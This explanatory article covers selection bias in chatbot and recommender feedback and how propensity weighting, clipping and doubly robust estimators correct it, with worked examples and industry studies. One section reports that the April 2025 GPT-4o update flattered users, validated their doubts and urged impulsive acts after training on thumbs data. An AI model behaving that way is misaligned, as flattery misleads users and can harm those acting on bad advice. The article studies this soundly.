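Morandi and Viswanathan tested whether statistical methods can recover the true share of satisfied users from thumbs alone. They used a public dataset of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored out of ten, and counted users as satisfied if the score was seven or more, as it was for about 62%. They sorted the requests into 18 topics, dropped those that fitted none (about half), and simulated which users would respond. Satisfied users responded 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic. The response rate for dissatisfied users was the satisfied users'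 rate multiplied by a factor that varied by topic, from 1 to a set maximum.

The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth, in percentage points.

| Maximum factor | Plain average of thumbs | Weighted by topic | With prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract says the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. The method in the last column was off by 4 to 13 points throughout. It was clearly more accurate than the alternatives when dissatisfied users responded more often, but less accurate than the alternatives otherwise.

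That method is a *hierarchical Bayesian* model. It starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows the ranges using the data. Topics with little feedback borrow information from the others. The starting ranges matter a great deal here, because the data alone can't settle the answer. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 30 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. All of these explanations fit equally well:

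| Share of satisfied users who respond | Share of dissatisfied users who respond | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 25% | 80% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 60% |
| 8% | 8% | 37.5% |

Morandi and Viswanathan therefore supply two facts about users' habits. Satisfied users respond about 7% of the time, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The second fact alone is enough for a rough answer:

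satisfied / dissatisfied = thumbs-up / thumbs-down × 2.5 = 30/50 × 2.5 = 1.5

This means that 60% of users are satisfied. But the model treats the factor of 2.5 as uncertain, and factors of 1.4 and 4.6, roughly the ends of its central range, would give 46% and 73%. Because of this uncertainty, the model's 95% intervals were typically 40 points wide in 50 repeated simulations, though they always contained the true value. The test was also favourable to the model, since satisfied users in the simulation responded 7% of the time on average, exactly as the model assumed.

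On a real product, the source of the two facts is less clear. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading them off a dashboard. But a dashboard shows thumbs-up as a share of *all* conversations, so the operator has to guess how many users are satisfied, and Morandi and Viswanathan propose assuming that half are. In the example, 30 of 500 satisfied users and 50 of 500 dissatisfied ones would then have responded, which makes the factor 50/30. The formula then gives 30/50 × 50/30 = 1, or 50% satisfied, which is what the operator assumed.

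Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this is not circular, because the starting ranges are wide and the operator sets them only once. If people's habits stay the same, the method could show whether a product is getting better or worse. But the operator needs outside information to find out how good the product is. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest having people judge a small sample of conversations, which would show how far off the estimate is.

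### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

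OpenAI blamed its training signals. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI said the thumbs data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

One reason thumbs data can reward flattery is selection. Suppose plain and flattering answers each please 60% of users, but 2% of pleased users press thumbs-up after a plain answer and 6% after a flattering one. If 5% of displeased users press thumbs-down in both cases, 1,000 plain answers will get 12 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, while 1,000 flattering answers will get 36 and 20. A model trained on these thumbs will learn to flatter, even though plain answers please just as many users.

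The other reason is that people may sincerely like being flattered. Even if everybody voted, training would favour flattery if 60% liked the plain answers and 75% liked the flattering ones. No opinions would be missing, so correcting for selection could not help.

The public accounts don't show how much each reason contributed, but they suggest that sincere liking played a part. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users rated the new version well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Those ratings persuaded OpenAI to release it, even though some of its testers felt the model was slightly off. But users may also have chosen whether to give those ratings, so the A/B results aren't conclusive. Asking a random sample of users to rate their answers, as Marlin and colleagues did with songs, would separate the two explanations.

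OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records approval at that moment, which is only a proxy for whether the answer helped the person. Someone may sincerely enjoy hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant, then regret the plan a month later. OpenAI says it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

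### What complaints add

Developers could have another model judge every conversation instead of relying on sparse, potentially misleading user feedback, but *UXBench* (2026) suggests that this would miss many failures. It tested 26 models on predicting whether users had given good or bad feedback. The best was right about 89.1% of the good interactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and all 26 leaned towards favourable judgments. If complaints are overrepresented in a feedback log, replacing it with an AI judge's ratings could therefore leave them underrepresented.

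Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' complaints contain information that models can't easily work out for themselves. They studied what people write in the conversation, such as "that's the wrong library", rather than thumbs ratings. They gave a model a faulty answer to improve, with or without the complaint, and had another model check whether the new answer fixed the problem.

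| Faulty answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors added on purpose | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Errors added on purpose | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

Earlier research had found such feedback noisy and hard to use, partly because of the AI judges, Don-Yehiya and colleagues think. They picked out the real conversations where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. When a strong judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it chose the correct one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In a test on the deliberate errors, the large model was less accurate at judging problems it had been unable to fix without help. Such a judge would therefore tend to undervalue feedback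 in the cases where a model needs it.

The evidence is stronger for the deliberate errors, where people mostly agreed with the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed, than for the real conversations, where agreement was only modestly better than chance. The check also assessed whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The researchers used only the complaints that seemed relevant to anyone asking the same question, about half of the total, and left out those that reflected personal taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan.

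These results are consistent with the evidence of selection bias, because a developer can learn from a complaint exactly what went wrong in one conversation without learning how many silent users had the same problem. Users also have to notice an error before they can complain about it. In the tests with deliberate errors, the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint, so the simulated user always knew about it. A real user may ask for a database command that deletes inactive accounts, get one that deletes every account, and press thumbs-up before running it.

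## How does propensity weighting work, and what does it need to know?

In the earlier chatbot example, 1,000 conversations produced 30 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. If the operator knew that 5% of satisfied users and 12.5% of dissatisfied users respond, each thumbs-up would represent 20 satisfied users and each thumbs-down 8 dissatisfied users. The totals would then be 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied. Propensity weighting does the same for any log. It weights each record by one divided by the episode's selection probability, or *propensity*.

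### The estimator and its proof

Suppose *n* episodes take place, whether or not anyone records them. An episode has return *r* and propensity *p*, and *o* is 1 if it reaches the log and 0 if it doesn't. The *inverse-propensity* estimate of the average return is

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *o* × *r* / *p*

where Σ means the sum over all episodes. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over all the logs that the same episodes could have left. To prove this, take a single episode. It contributes *r*/*p* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is *p* × *r*/*p* = *r*. Adding up these averages and dividing by *n* gives the true average return.

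The proof requires every *p* to be correct and above zero. Schnabel and colleagues point out that the losses don't have to be independent, so the proof still holds if one computer fault can wipe out a whole afternoon of calls. In their film experiment, where they set the chance of revealing each rating themselves, weighting brought the average estimates for both sets of predictions back to the true errors.

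An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one log. The variance of a single episode's contribution is *r*² × (1 − *p*)/*p*. This is zero for an episode that is certain to reach the log, 4*r*² if *p* is 0.2, and 99*r*² if *p* is 0.01.

### Choosing an action and recording it

A successful call with fix A can be missing from the help desk's log because staff used B instead, or because they used A and lost the record. The *action propensity* is the probability that the logging policy chooses the action, π₀(*a*|*s*). The *recording propensity* is the probability that a call appears in the log, given that it took place.

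Action propensities matter for estimating how a different policy π would perform. Each record then gets the weight π(*a*|*s*)/π₀(*a*|*s*). Suppose the manager is considering a policy that uses A in 80% of calls. It would succeed 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. Staff chose by flipping a coin, so A's calls get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B's get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

In the original log, which has every success but only 90% of A's failures and 20% of B's, each call also needs a recording weight:

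| Kind of call | In the log | Action weight | Recording weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 300 | 1.6 | 1 | 480 |
| A, failure | 180 | 1.6 | 1/0.9 | 320 |
| B, success | 200 | 0.4 | 1 | 80 |
| B, failure | 60 | 0.4 | 1/0.2 | 120 |

The successes add up to 560 out of 1,000, or 56%. With the action weights alone, the estimate would be 64%. With the recording weights alone, it would be 50%, which is the staff's own success rate. (These figures divide by the sum of the weights, because a log with missing calls may not show how many took place.)

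Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025) multiply the two weights in the same way in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, but they assume that the chance of observing a reward depends only on the situation. Under that assumption, every call at the help desk would get the same recording weight, so the recording weights would correct nothing.

### Restoring the ranking

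A recording weight must depend on everything that affects whether a call is logged. The log contains 96% of A's calls and 52% of B's, so an analyst might weight by the fix alone.

| Recording weights | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| By fix: 1/0.96 for A, 1/0.52 for B | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| By fix and outcome | 60% | 40% |

Weighting by the fix changes neither success rate, because it multiplies B's successes and failures by the same number. With the weights in the last row, B's 60 recorded failures count as 300, which brings B's success rate back below A's.

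Those weights are hard to find. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that a log alone is not in general enough to determine propensities that depend on the missing outcome, even when the analyst assumes a specific form for the equations. A shadow variable can supply the missing information, and so can a count. Suppose the telephone exchange shows that staff used B 500 times, and the desk is sure that it recorded all 200 successes. Then there were 300 failures, of which the log has 60, or 20%. The count alone gives B's success rate, but the weights also correct other averages, such as the average length of a call.

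Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, warn that weighting is sensitive to errors in the propensity model when some of the estimated propensities are small. If the analyst puts the recording rate for A's failures at 80% instead of 90%, A's estimated success rate falls from 60% to 57%. The same ten-point error for B's failures, 10% instead of 20%, lowers B's estimated success rate from 40% to 25%.

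### The price in precision

After weighting, 60 records do the work of 300, so an unusual handful of failures can move the result a long way. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For B it is

(200 × 1 + 60 × 5)² / (200 × 1² + 60 × 5²) = 250,000 / 1,700 ≈ 147

B's 260 records therefore carry about as much information as 147 equally weighted ones. A's weights are nearly equal, so its 480 records are equivalent to 479.

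The formula is an approximation, and *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it works when the weights are only weakly correlated with the quantity being averaged. Here the two are correlated, because every failure has a larger weight than every success. Calculating the standard error directly gives 3.5 percentage points, the same as about 192 equally weighted records would give. With all 500 calls on record, it would have been 2.2 points.

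### What a log of successes can still give

Suppose the desk throws away every failure and keeps half of the successes, whichever fix staff used. The log then has 150 successes with A and 100 with B. Dividing each count by its action propensity of 0.5 gives 300 and 200, so A succeeds 1.5 times as often as B.

This works because dividing the success-conditioning formula by π₀(*a*|*s*) leaves *Q(s, a)* / *V(s)*, the action's success rate relative to the average. The division matters most when the logging policy heavily favors one action. If staff had used A in 900 of the 1,000 calls, there would have been 540 successes with A and 40 with B, a ratio of 13.5 to 1. Dividing by the probability of choosing each action again gives 540/0.9 = 600 for A and 40/0.1 = 400 for B.

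This is enough to pick the better fix, whereas trainees who imitated the successes would use A only 60% of the time. It is also enough to compare policies, because the average action weight over the kept successes equals the new policy's success rate divided by the old one's. For the policy that uses A in 80% of calls, that average is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.12, which matches the ratio of 56% to 50%.

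The absolute rates remain unknown, because success rates of 60% and 40% would produce the same proportions as 30% and 20%, or 90% and 60%. Beyond these proportions, the analyst can infer only that B's rate is at most two-thirds, since A's cannot exceed 100%.

Even the ratio depends on successes from A and B being kept at the same rate. With the calls staff chose to submit, the same calculation would make B look three times as good as A, unless the analyst also knew the submission rates and divided by them.

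### Overlap

Weighting can only change how much existing records count. It therefore requires *overlap*, which means that every action the new policy might take has some chance of being taken under the logging policy, and every relevant kind of episode has some chance of being recorded.

Suppose the manager wants to evaluate a policy that uses A half the time and a new fix, C, the other half. Staff have never used C, so the records contain no information about how well it works. With complete records of the other calls, the inverse-propensity estimate is 0.5 × 60% = 30%, which amounts to assuming that C always fails. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 60%, which amounts to assuming that C works as well as A.

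The average weight is one warning sign. When overlap holds, the action weights in a large log with no missing records average 1, but here they average 0.5.

### Weights multiply in long episodes

In an episode with several decisions, the action weight is the product of the weights at each step. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose staff flip a coin at every step, and the new policy picks the first of two actions 80% of the time. The average squared weight is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36 for one step and 1.36 to the power *H* for *H* steps. Dividing 1,000 episodes by this number gives a rough effective sample size:

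| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 735 |
| 10 | 22 | 46 |
| 20 | 469 | 2 |

In very long episodes, the problem may not be visible in the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation in which 100,000 episodes gave a lower estimated variance of the weights for 64 steps than for 32. The true variance cannot fall as steps are added. The estimate fell because episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

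Unbiased estimates can also rank the worse policy higher most of the time. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, simulated an agent in a row of ten positions. Going left always earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last position, where it earns 10 points every time. Over 200 steps, a policy that goes right 99% of the time earns about 1,700 points, while one that goes left 99% of the time earns about 200. With 1,000 episodes from an agent that went left or right with equal probability, weighting gave the worse policy the higher estimate around 60% of the time. Dividing by the sum of the weights raised that rate to around 95%.

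The better policy earns its points in long runs to the right, which a coin-flipping agent rarely produces. Logs without such a run underestimate the policy's value. Very rarely, a log contains one with a very large weight, and the resulting overestimate balances the underestimates.

Doroudi and colleagues found a similar bias towards short episodes. In their second example, half of the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. One policy does well in the short episodes and earns 1.39 on average, and the other does well in the long ones and earns 39.52. The median weighted estimate was 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second, because nearly all the weight fell on short episodes. This bias could mislead the developer of a chatbot or an educational game, whose users can leave whenever they like.

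Some methods shorten the product or avoid it. Jiang and Li describe a version that weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point, since later decisions cannot have affected it. If the recorded situation contains everything that matters for what happens next, an analyst can instead weight each situation by how much more often the new policy would reach it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the product is then unnecessary, but the analyst has to estimate those frequencies. Wang and colleagues' correction for episodes that break off also avoids the product by weighting one transition at a time within the Bellman equation.

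### Clipping

Capping the weights is the simplest way to stop a few records from dominating. A *clipped* estimate replaces every weight *w* with min(*w*, *M*), where *M* is the largest weight allowed. The cost is bias, because the records with the largest weights stand for the episodes that the log is shortest of. For fix B, the trade looks like this:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated success rate of B | Effective sample size |
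|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 260 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 233 |
| 3 | 52.6% | 195 |
| 5 | 40% | 147 |

A's estimate is 60% with any cap of 2 or more. With a cap of 2, B again ranks above A. With a cap of 3, A correctly ranks above B, but the estimated gap between them is wrong.

Clipping is common in the training of language models. To save time, developers train a model on answers from a slightly older version, and the weight of each answer is the product of the weights of its words or word fragments. If the new version makes each of 1,000 fragments just 1% more probable, the answer's weight is about 21,000. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this product as the correct weight in theory but too unstable to use directly. Because the product's range depends on the length of the text so far, the method adjusts the cap to that length instead of using a fixed one.

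Huang and colleagues trained a model on maths answers from up to ten updates earlier, capping each answer's weight at 8, the setting that had delayed failure longest. Training still collapsed, and the effective sample size fell before it did. They therefore take smaller training steps whenever the effective sample size drops, and add a baseline that reduces the variance. On a long tool-use task, their method took about 42 hours to reach the accuracy that training on up-to-date answers reached in 105.

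### Self-normalisation

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* is called *self-normalisation*:

estimate = Σ *w* × *r* / Σ *w*

Suppose staff flip a coin for ten calls and happen to use A in seven, all successfully. To estimate the success rate of always using A, we give each of these seven calls a weight of 2. The ordinary estimate divides the weighted successes by the number of calls, which gives 14/10 = 140%, an impossible rate. The self-normalised estimate divides them by the total weight instead, which gives 14/14 = 100%. This estimate always lies within the range of the recorded returns, and it usually varies less from one log to another.

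In exchange, it has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples another correction is at least as accurate. It subtracts a constant β from every return before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

estimate = β + (1/*n*) × Σ *w* × (*r* − β)

The best β is the covariance of *w* and *w* × *r* divided by the variance of *w*. In large samples, self-normalisation behaves as if β were set to the new policy's true value, which is usually not the best choice. Estimating β from the same log brings back a small bias, but splitting the data avoids this. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs.

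### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to predict every return with a model and use the weights only to correct the predictions. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, do this for logged decisions. Let *q̂* be the predicted return of the action that the new policy would take, *p̂* the estimated chance that the log contains that action, and *o* either 1 or 0 according to whether it does. The estimate is

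(1/*n*) × Σ [ *q̂* + *o* × (*r* − *q̂*) / *p̂* ]

The method is called *doubly robust* because its estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. The corrections average zero when the predictions are right, whatever the weights are, and they remove any error in the predictions when the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average product of the two errors, (*q̂* − *q*) × (1 − *p*/*p̂*), where *q* and *p* are the true values.

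Suppose the manager wants to know the success rate of always using A, which is 60%. A model predicts 70%, and the manager thinks staff used A in 40% of calls when they used it in 50%. Weighting alone gives 60% × 0.5/0.4 = 75%. The doubly robust estimate is 70% + (60% − 70%) × 0.5/0.4 = 57.5%, which is closer to the true rate than either the model's prediction or the weighted estimate.

That advantage disappears when the propensity is badly wrong. If the manager thinks staff used A in only 10% of calls, the doubly robust estimate is 70% − 10% × 0.5/0.1 = 20%, much worse than the prediction alone. Kang and Schafer found in simulations that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one." *Comment* (2007) adds that doubly robust estimates can be skewed and unstable when the weights vary widely, and that filling in the missing outcomes with predictions may then work better.

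The method also doesn't help when the loss of records depends on the outcome and neither model accounts for this. A model trained on the help desk's log will predict that B succeeds 76.9% of the time. The recorded B calls have that same average success rate, so the correction is zero whatever weight they get, and the estimate stays at 76.9%.

For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the formula backwards from the last step, using the corrected value of the rest of the episode as part of each step's return. Good predictions can greatly reduce the variance from the choice of actions, but not the variance from luck in the rewards or next situations. To keep the estimate unbiased, the analyst must also test a policy on episodes that were not used to produce it.

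When few viewers rate a film, Takehi and colleagues predict the rating from clicks and viewing time, which the service records for everyone. They apply the large recording weight only to the difference between the actual rating and this prediction. This usually reduces the variance if clicks and viewing time improve the predictions.

### How a learner can exploit the weights

The proof that weighting is unbiased applies to a policy chosen without looking at the log. A learner that searches for the policy with the highest estimate can find one whose estimate is high only because of its weights. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this *propensity overfitting*.

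Suppose the help desk has ten fixes and 100 calls, each about a different fault. Staff pick fixes at random, and 30 calls succeed. A learner can choose a fix for each fault separately, so a call has a weight of 10 if the learner chooses the same fix as staff did, and zero otherwise.

- If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, copying all the successes gives an estimated average of 30 × 10/100 = 3 successes per call.
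- If a success scores 0 and a failure −1, avoiding every fix that failed gives an estimate of 0, the best possible score. The learner has simply picked fixes that nobody tried on those faults.

Swaminathan and Joachims found both patterns in tests on four labelling datasets. On one, where each document could have up to 22 labels, their older method got about 17 labels wrong per document when the scores were penalties for errors, which is worse than guessing. The average weight was 0.000, so the method had learned to avoid almost everything in the log. With self-normalisation, the average weight was 0.94 and the method got about two labels wrong per document.

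Self-normalisation removes the impossible scores and the dependence on how the scores are written, but the incentive to avoid failures remains. At the help desk, copying the 30 successes and avoiding the 70 failures gives a self-normalised estimate of 100%. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that the problem is worse without overlap, because a learner can raise its estimate by moving away from the logged data and shrinking the sum of the weights.

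Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill explain in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* why this is dangerous in medicine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mildly ill and 90% of them recover, while the other half are severely ill and 50% recover, whatever the treatment. Every policy then has a true recovery rate of 70%. But if a learner recommends treatments that the severely ill patients in the log didn't receive, those patients get zero weight and the self-normalised estimate rises to 90%, even though a policy can't choose how ill its patients are.

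Several common safeguards fail here. A separate validation set contains the same kinds of patients, so a policy that avoids the logged treatments of the severely ill can look good there too. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because it shifts all self-normalised estimates by the same amount. Doubly robust methods can still favour patients who did better than predicted. Averaging the weights separately for each kind of patient is a more useful check, since each average should be close to 1.

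Liu and colleagues instead allow only treatments that doctors gave to similar patients. They tested this on a simulator of brain-tumour treatment, where random decisions score 0 and the best policy found by direct trial scores 100. Their policies averaged 95.9, and the weighted estimates were about 1 point too low. A similar method without the restriction averaged 77.3, and its estimates were about 16 points too high.

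The restriction isn't always the best option. When the researchers changed the simulator so that the recorded situation contained everything relevant, their method averaged 89.5, while a pessimistic method based on dynamic programming averaged 100.0. The restriction also doesn't remove the loss of precision. On real sepsis records, the estimate for their learned policy had an effective sample size of 437 from 2,995 test patients.

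## Has propensity weighting worked on real logs?

In the help desk example, the weights were exactly right because every recording rate was known. With a real log, analysts have to estimate the rates and then find a way to check the result. Ratings held out from the same log have the same gaps, so the best check is a second set of outcomes collected without selection, which few logs have.

### Random songs and random coats

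Schnabel and colleagues had two such sets. One is the LaunchCast data, with over 300,000 self-chosen song ratings from 15,400 users and the random-song ratings from 5,400 of them. They made the other by building a small online shop with 300 coats and asking 290 paid online workers to find the coat they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random. The researchers trained a model on the self-chosen ratings in each set and tested it on the random ones.

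The model was *matrix factorisation*, which gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. One number might represent how much a song relies on guitars, and the matching number how much a user likes guitars. To predict a rating, the model multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and adjusts for generous users and popular songs. Ordinary training minimises the total squared error on the known ratings. The weighted version first divides each squared error by that rating's propensity.

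| Error on random items | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Songs, squared error | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Songs, absolute error | 1.154 | 0.810 |
| Coats, squared error | 1.202 | 1.093 |
| Coats, absolute error | 0.920 | 0.860 |

Propensity weighting cut the squared error by 48% for songs and 9% for coats. The best published model for the songs until then, by Marlin and Zemel, had a larger squared error (1.115) than the weighted model but a smaller absolute error (0.770).

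The song and coat weights came from different information. For songs, the propensity depended on the rating itself. Five-star ratings are about 9.5 times as common among the self-chosen ratings as among the random ones, so by Bayes' rule a five-star opinion is about 9.5 times as likely to be logged as opinions are on average. This calculation needs some random ratings, so the researchers set aside 5% of them, about 2,700, and tested on the rest. For coats, they predicted the propensities from recorded facts, such as the worker's age group, the coat's colour and whether the shop promoted it. This difference may be why weighting helped less with coats, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

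In the song data, users rated songs they chose much higher than songs picked at random. Weights that favour low ratings lower the predictions, which reduces the error even if the order of the songs stays the same. Schnabel and colleagues measured only rating errors on these two datasets, so it is unclear how much better the recommendations would have been.

They also tested weighting with inaccurate propensities, using film ratings for which they controlled the selection. They estimated the propensities from smaller and smaller random samples, and weighting never did worse than no weighting. Sometimes the estimated propensities worked better than the true ones, because they also correct for chance. In the earlier example of ten coin-flip calls, dividing by fix A's observed share of 0.7 instead of its true propensity of 0.5 gives a success rate of 100% instead of an impossible 140%. The film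 test was fairly easy, however, because the chance of observing a rating depended only on its value, as the propensity model assumed. The estimates were therefore noisy but had the right form.

### Google's satisfaction surveys

A company can also ask users for their opinions. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a large recommender at Google that asks users how satisfied they were with an item they recently chose. The service shows these surveys uniformly to all users, but only about 2% of the surveys are answered. Groups with higher response rates also gave higher scores, so the answers probably overstate how satisfied users are.

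Google trains a model on survey answers to predict how satisfied any user would be with any item, and the recommender uses the predictions when it ranks items. The researchers also trained this model to predict whether a user will respond to a survey. Both tasks start from the same numerical descriptions of the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day, but each has its own branch of the network. The satisfaction branch learns from answered surveys, and the response branch learns from all surveys. The two branches train together, and the satisfaction branch weights each answer by one divided by the response probability that the other branch predicts.

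With about 49 unanswered surveys for every answered one, the second branch was slow to learn. The researchers therefore discarded unanswered surveys until both kinds were equally common, then converted the predictions back to the original scale. For example, a prediction of 60% on the balanced data means odds of 1.5 to 1. Accounting for the discarded surveys divides these odds by 49, which gives a response probability of about 3%. This method made training faster and the response predictions more accurate.

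The researchers also clipped the weights at both ends, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates. If these were 1% and 3%, every weight would lie between 33 and 100. An answer from someone with a 0.5% chance of responding should count 200 times but would count only 100 times.

On past surveys, weighting reduced prediction error where a response was unlikely and didn't increase it elsewhere, but this test covers only people who answered. The live experiment is better evidence because it changed what people saw. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted models across six ranges of response rate. With weighting, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly over all users. It fell in almost all of the ranges, most where response rates were low, and rose slightly in the highest range, where 2.6% to 4.8% of surveys got an answer.

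The researchers don't explain how they measured unsatisfying engagement. If they used survey answers, the result could suffer from the same selection effect. They also formed the user groups by assigning browser cookies at random. Random groups should be much alike, so some of the spread in their response rates may be due to chance, which makes the pattern across the ranges harder to interpret.

### What recorded features leave uncorrected

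Weights based only on recorded features correct only for the selection that those features explain. Suppose a service sends a survey to 10,000 frequent users, 80% of whom are satisfied, and 10,000 occasional users, 50% of whom are satisfied. Overall, 65% of the users are satisfied. The table shows two ways the users might respond.

| Who answers | Plain average of the answers | Weighted by kind of user |
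|---|---|---|
| 3% of frequent users, 1% of occasional users | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| The same rates for satisfied users, half those rates for dissatisfied ones | 84.1% | 77.8% |

In the second row, weighting removes only about a third of the error. Satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same kind get the same weight, so satisfied users remain overrepresented among both frequent and occasional users. This happens even if the response model correctly predicts that 2.7% of frequent users and 0.75% of occasional users will answer.

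Google's researchers recognise the problem in principle. Their causal diagram includes an unrecorded factor that affects both whether people answer and what they say. They write that the estimate is unbiased when the propensities are accurate, but this is true only if the propensities are accurate for satisfied and dissatisfied users separately.

The weights may do even less if the satisfaction model already uses the same features. In the second row, among users who answer, 89% of the frequent users and 67% of the occasional users are satisfied. The weights change neither figure, just as weighting by the fix alone changed neither success rate at the help desk. A flexible enough model with enough data would therefore make the same predictions with or without the weights. Weighting matters when the model can't fit both groups well, because it shifts accuracy from people who answer often to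 people who rarely do. The results of the live experiment fit this explanation, including the small loss among the users who answered most.

### TikTok's surveys

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea at TikTok in *USM* (Unbiased Survey Modeling). The app places short surveys between videos. One asks whether the user liked a recent video, and another whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. The weights come from a separate model that predicts whether a user will submit an answer. One of that model's most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before.

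The researchers also tested a better network for predicting the answers, which makes more use of details such as language, region and device. The table shows each model's *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| What the model predicts | Original network | Original, weighted | Better network | Better, weighted |
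|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction answer | 0.7416 | 0.7664 | 0.7720 | 0.7722 |
| Complaint about sexual content | 0.7531 | 0.7808 | 0.7956 | 0.7966 |
| Complaint that a video is inappropriate | 0.7846 | 0.7963 | 0.8040 | 0.8061 |

Weighting clearly helped the original network but added at most 0.002 to the better one. One would expect this if weighting mainly helps models that make poor use of the recorded features.

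These figures cover only submitted surveys, so the researchers also tested how well the model ranked videos by each user's likes, dislikes and reports, which don't depend on who answers surveys. Weighting raised this score slightly, by about 0.005, for all three predictions, even with the better network.

In live tests, weighting reduced the share of survey answers that complained about sexual content by 1.44%, and the share that called a video inappropriate by 3.53%. When the researchers also weighted the answers used to measure the result, complaints about sexual content fell by 3.9%. They take the larger figure as confirmation that the method works. But the weights in the measurement came from the same kind of submission model as the weights in training, so a mistake in that model could affect both. After TikTok launched the complete system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%,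 though these figures don't separate the effect of weighting from that of the better network.

### Baidu's search log

Search engines should be a favourable case for weighting, because they record the position of every result. The Chinese search company Baidu has released a log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from 2022, along with nearly 400,000 pairs of searches and pages that experts rated for relevance from 0 to 4. In tests by the team that released the data, none of four methods of correcting for position did clearly better than no correction.

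Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated these experiments in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* after finding several problems with the originals. A random order had scored better than every model. More than a fifth of the entries were placeholders with no useful text. The original team had taken its position weights from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks.

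To estimate how often people notice each position, the researchers looked for pages that had appeared in different positions for the same search. If people click a page 10% of the time in first place and 5% of the time in third, they presumably notice third place half as often, so a click there gets a weight of 2. The researchers capped the weights at 10. Four methods produced similar estimates, all showing a strong preference for the top of the page.

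They trained small ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions, using fixed numerical descriptions of each page, and trained larger language models from scratch on more of the log. The table gives DCG scores, which are higher when pages the experts rated highly appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Training method | No correction | Propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one page at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
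| Small model, whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one page at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 |

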